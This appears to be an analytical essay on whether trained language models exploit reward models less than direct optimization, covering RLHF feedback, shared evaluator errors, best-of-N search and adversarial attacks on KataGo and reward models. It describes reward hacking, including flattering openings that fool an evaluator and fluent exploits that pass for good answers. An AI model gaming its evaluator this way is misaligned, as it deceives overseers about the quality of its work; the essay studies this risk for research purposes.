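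A critic of the essay replied that in ordinary RLHF, the problem only means that more human feedback is needed. When the model finds an exploit, people see the bad outputs and mark them down, and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model only has to be right about the outputs that the current model produces, and a KL penalty keeps these from changing too quickly. The other side largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF but thought that if people have to correct most exploits one by one, the number of labels might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. People also can't correct outputs they can't judge. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the main model may exploit the reward model faster than people can respond.

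Fresh feedback works well when results are easy to check. On the plug-insertion task, Liu and colleagues then trained the policy and its critic on new attempts by the robot. Success reached 98.3% within 30 minutes and 100% within an hour. But many of the tasks people want language models to do have no test as clear as whether a plug is in its socket.

### Errors that many inputs share

Sharing weights makes it harder to exploit errors that are specific to one input, but it does little against errors that many inputs have in common. Suppose an evaluator scores three possible replies to a prompt like this:

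| Reply | Evaluator's score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd wording tuned to this prompt | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Flattering opening that works on every prompt | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Plain, correct answer | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Direct optimization picks the odd wording, while a trained model that can't learn a separate wording for each prompt picks the flattery. The trained model's error is smaller, as the argument predicts, but its reply is nearly as bad as the one from direct optimization and much worse than the correct answer.

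Trained attackers can find errors that even very strong systems share. FAR.AI's essay describes an attacker that learned to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacker won 97% of its games after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and its exploit also worked against two other Go programs.

The best reply is that shared errors are easier to catch. If an exploit appears in 5% of a model's outputs, people who check 100 of them have a 99.4% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.95^100). If it appears in one output in 1,000, the chance is 9.5%. One correction may also remove a shared exploit from many prompts, which would reduce the amount of feedback needed. Both benefits depend on people recognizing the exploit, and flattery is harder to recognize than odd wording.

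### Long training on a narrow task

Developers may train a model for a long time on a few kinds of task. More training and more similar inputs reduce the trade-offs between inputs, until the model's outputs exploit the evaluator about as well as those found by a separate search for each input.

Some methods do this deliberately. In *Refinement-Based Flow Policy Optimization* (2026), the policy proposes actions, a search guided by the critic improves each one, and the policy then trains to produce the improved actions itself. Over many rounds, the weights absorb the results of the search, which would include any of the critic's errors that the search exploited. Liu and colleagues found that actions refined with the raw gradient were less stable training targets than those refined with RetraQ.

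But the robot-control experiment suggests that some protection remains even on narrow tasks. Each direct policy controlled one simulated body doing one task, which is very narrow by the standards of a language model, and it still led to less overestimation than the iterative policy. Marino and colleagues estimated that the amortization gaps were small compared with the total objective. A small gap can therefore accompany a noticeable difference in exploitation, at least when errors feed back into the evaluator. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference would last through much longer training.

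It is also hard to tell when the protection has gone. *FlowDPG* (2026) reports that after training, the critic scored a robot policy higher than human demonstrations, even though the policy's actions had moved only slightly away from those demonstrations. The paper points out that because the policy was trained against this critic, the higher scores could reflect either real gains or exploited errors, and that the small change in behavior doesn't rule out exploitation.

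### Searching at run time

The argument is about training, but many models now also search when people use them. A developer might sample 100 replies and show the user the one that a reward model scores highest, or an agent might revise its work until it passes an automated check. In both cases, the search optimizes a single output against the evaluator, so amortization offers no protection. Best-of-N failed badly on MolmoAct2, for example, even though the policy's weights never changed.

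One can answer that run-time search is dangerous only if it aims at the evaluator's score. A model that spends an hour reasoning about a theorem is searching for a proof, and its evaluator's errors matter only if the model considers them or gets feedback from the evaluator as it works. Even a search that aims at the score can improve true performance if it stays where the evaluator is accurate, as QGF and RetraQ did.

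However, staying near the original model doesn't guarantee staying near the evaluator's training data. Best-of-N chose only among actions the original policy had produced, and it still failed because the critic hadn't learned enough about them. Likewise, a KL penalty in RLHF helps only if the reward model is accurate near the original model.

### When training beats direct optimization

The evidence for premise 2 comes mainly from image classifiers. Against defended language models, trained attackers have succeeded where GCG, which relies on token gradients, failed completely. Reward models are usually language models too, so the premise may be false for them, and they are the case that matters most to developers.

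GCG may be a poor representative of direct optimization, since newer token searches and language models with no attack training have both beaten it. A search that worked as well on text as PGD does on pixels might well exploit a reward model more than training does. The argument's premise could therefore hold for an ideal optimizer, but developers have to choose among existing methods. If direct search on text remains weak, training could be the more effective way to exploit a reward model, which would reverse the argument's conclusion.

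The two methods may also produce different kinds of exploit. Token search tends to find gibberish that people would reject, but a trained model's fluent exploits could pass for good answers. The fluent exploits could therefore cause more trouble, even if the errors behind them are smaller. To compare the two methods, researchers would need to run both against the same frozen reward model and have people grade the outputs without knowing which method produced each one.
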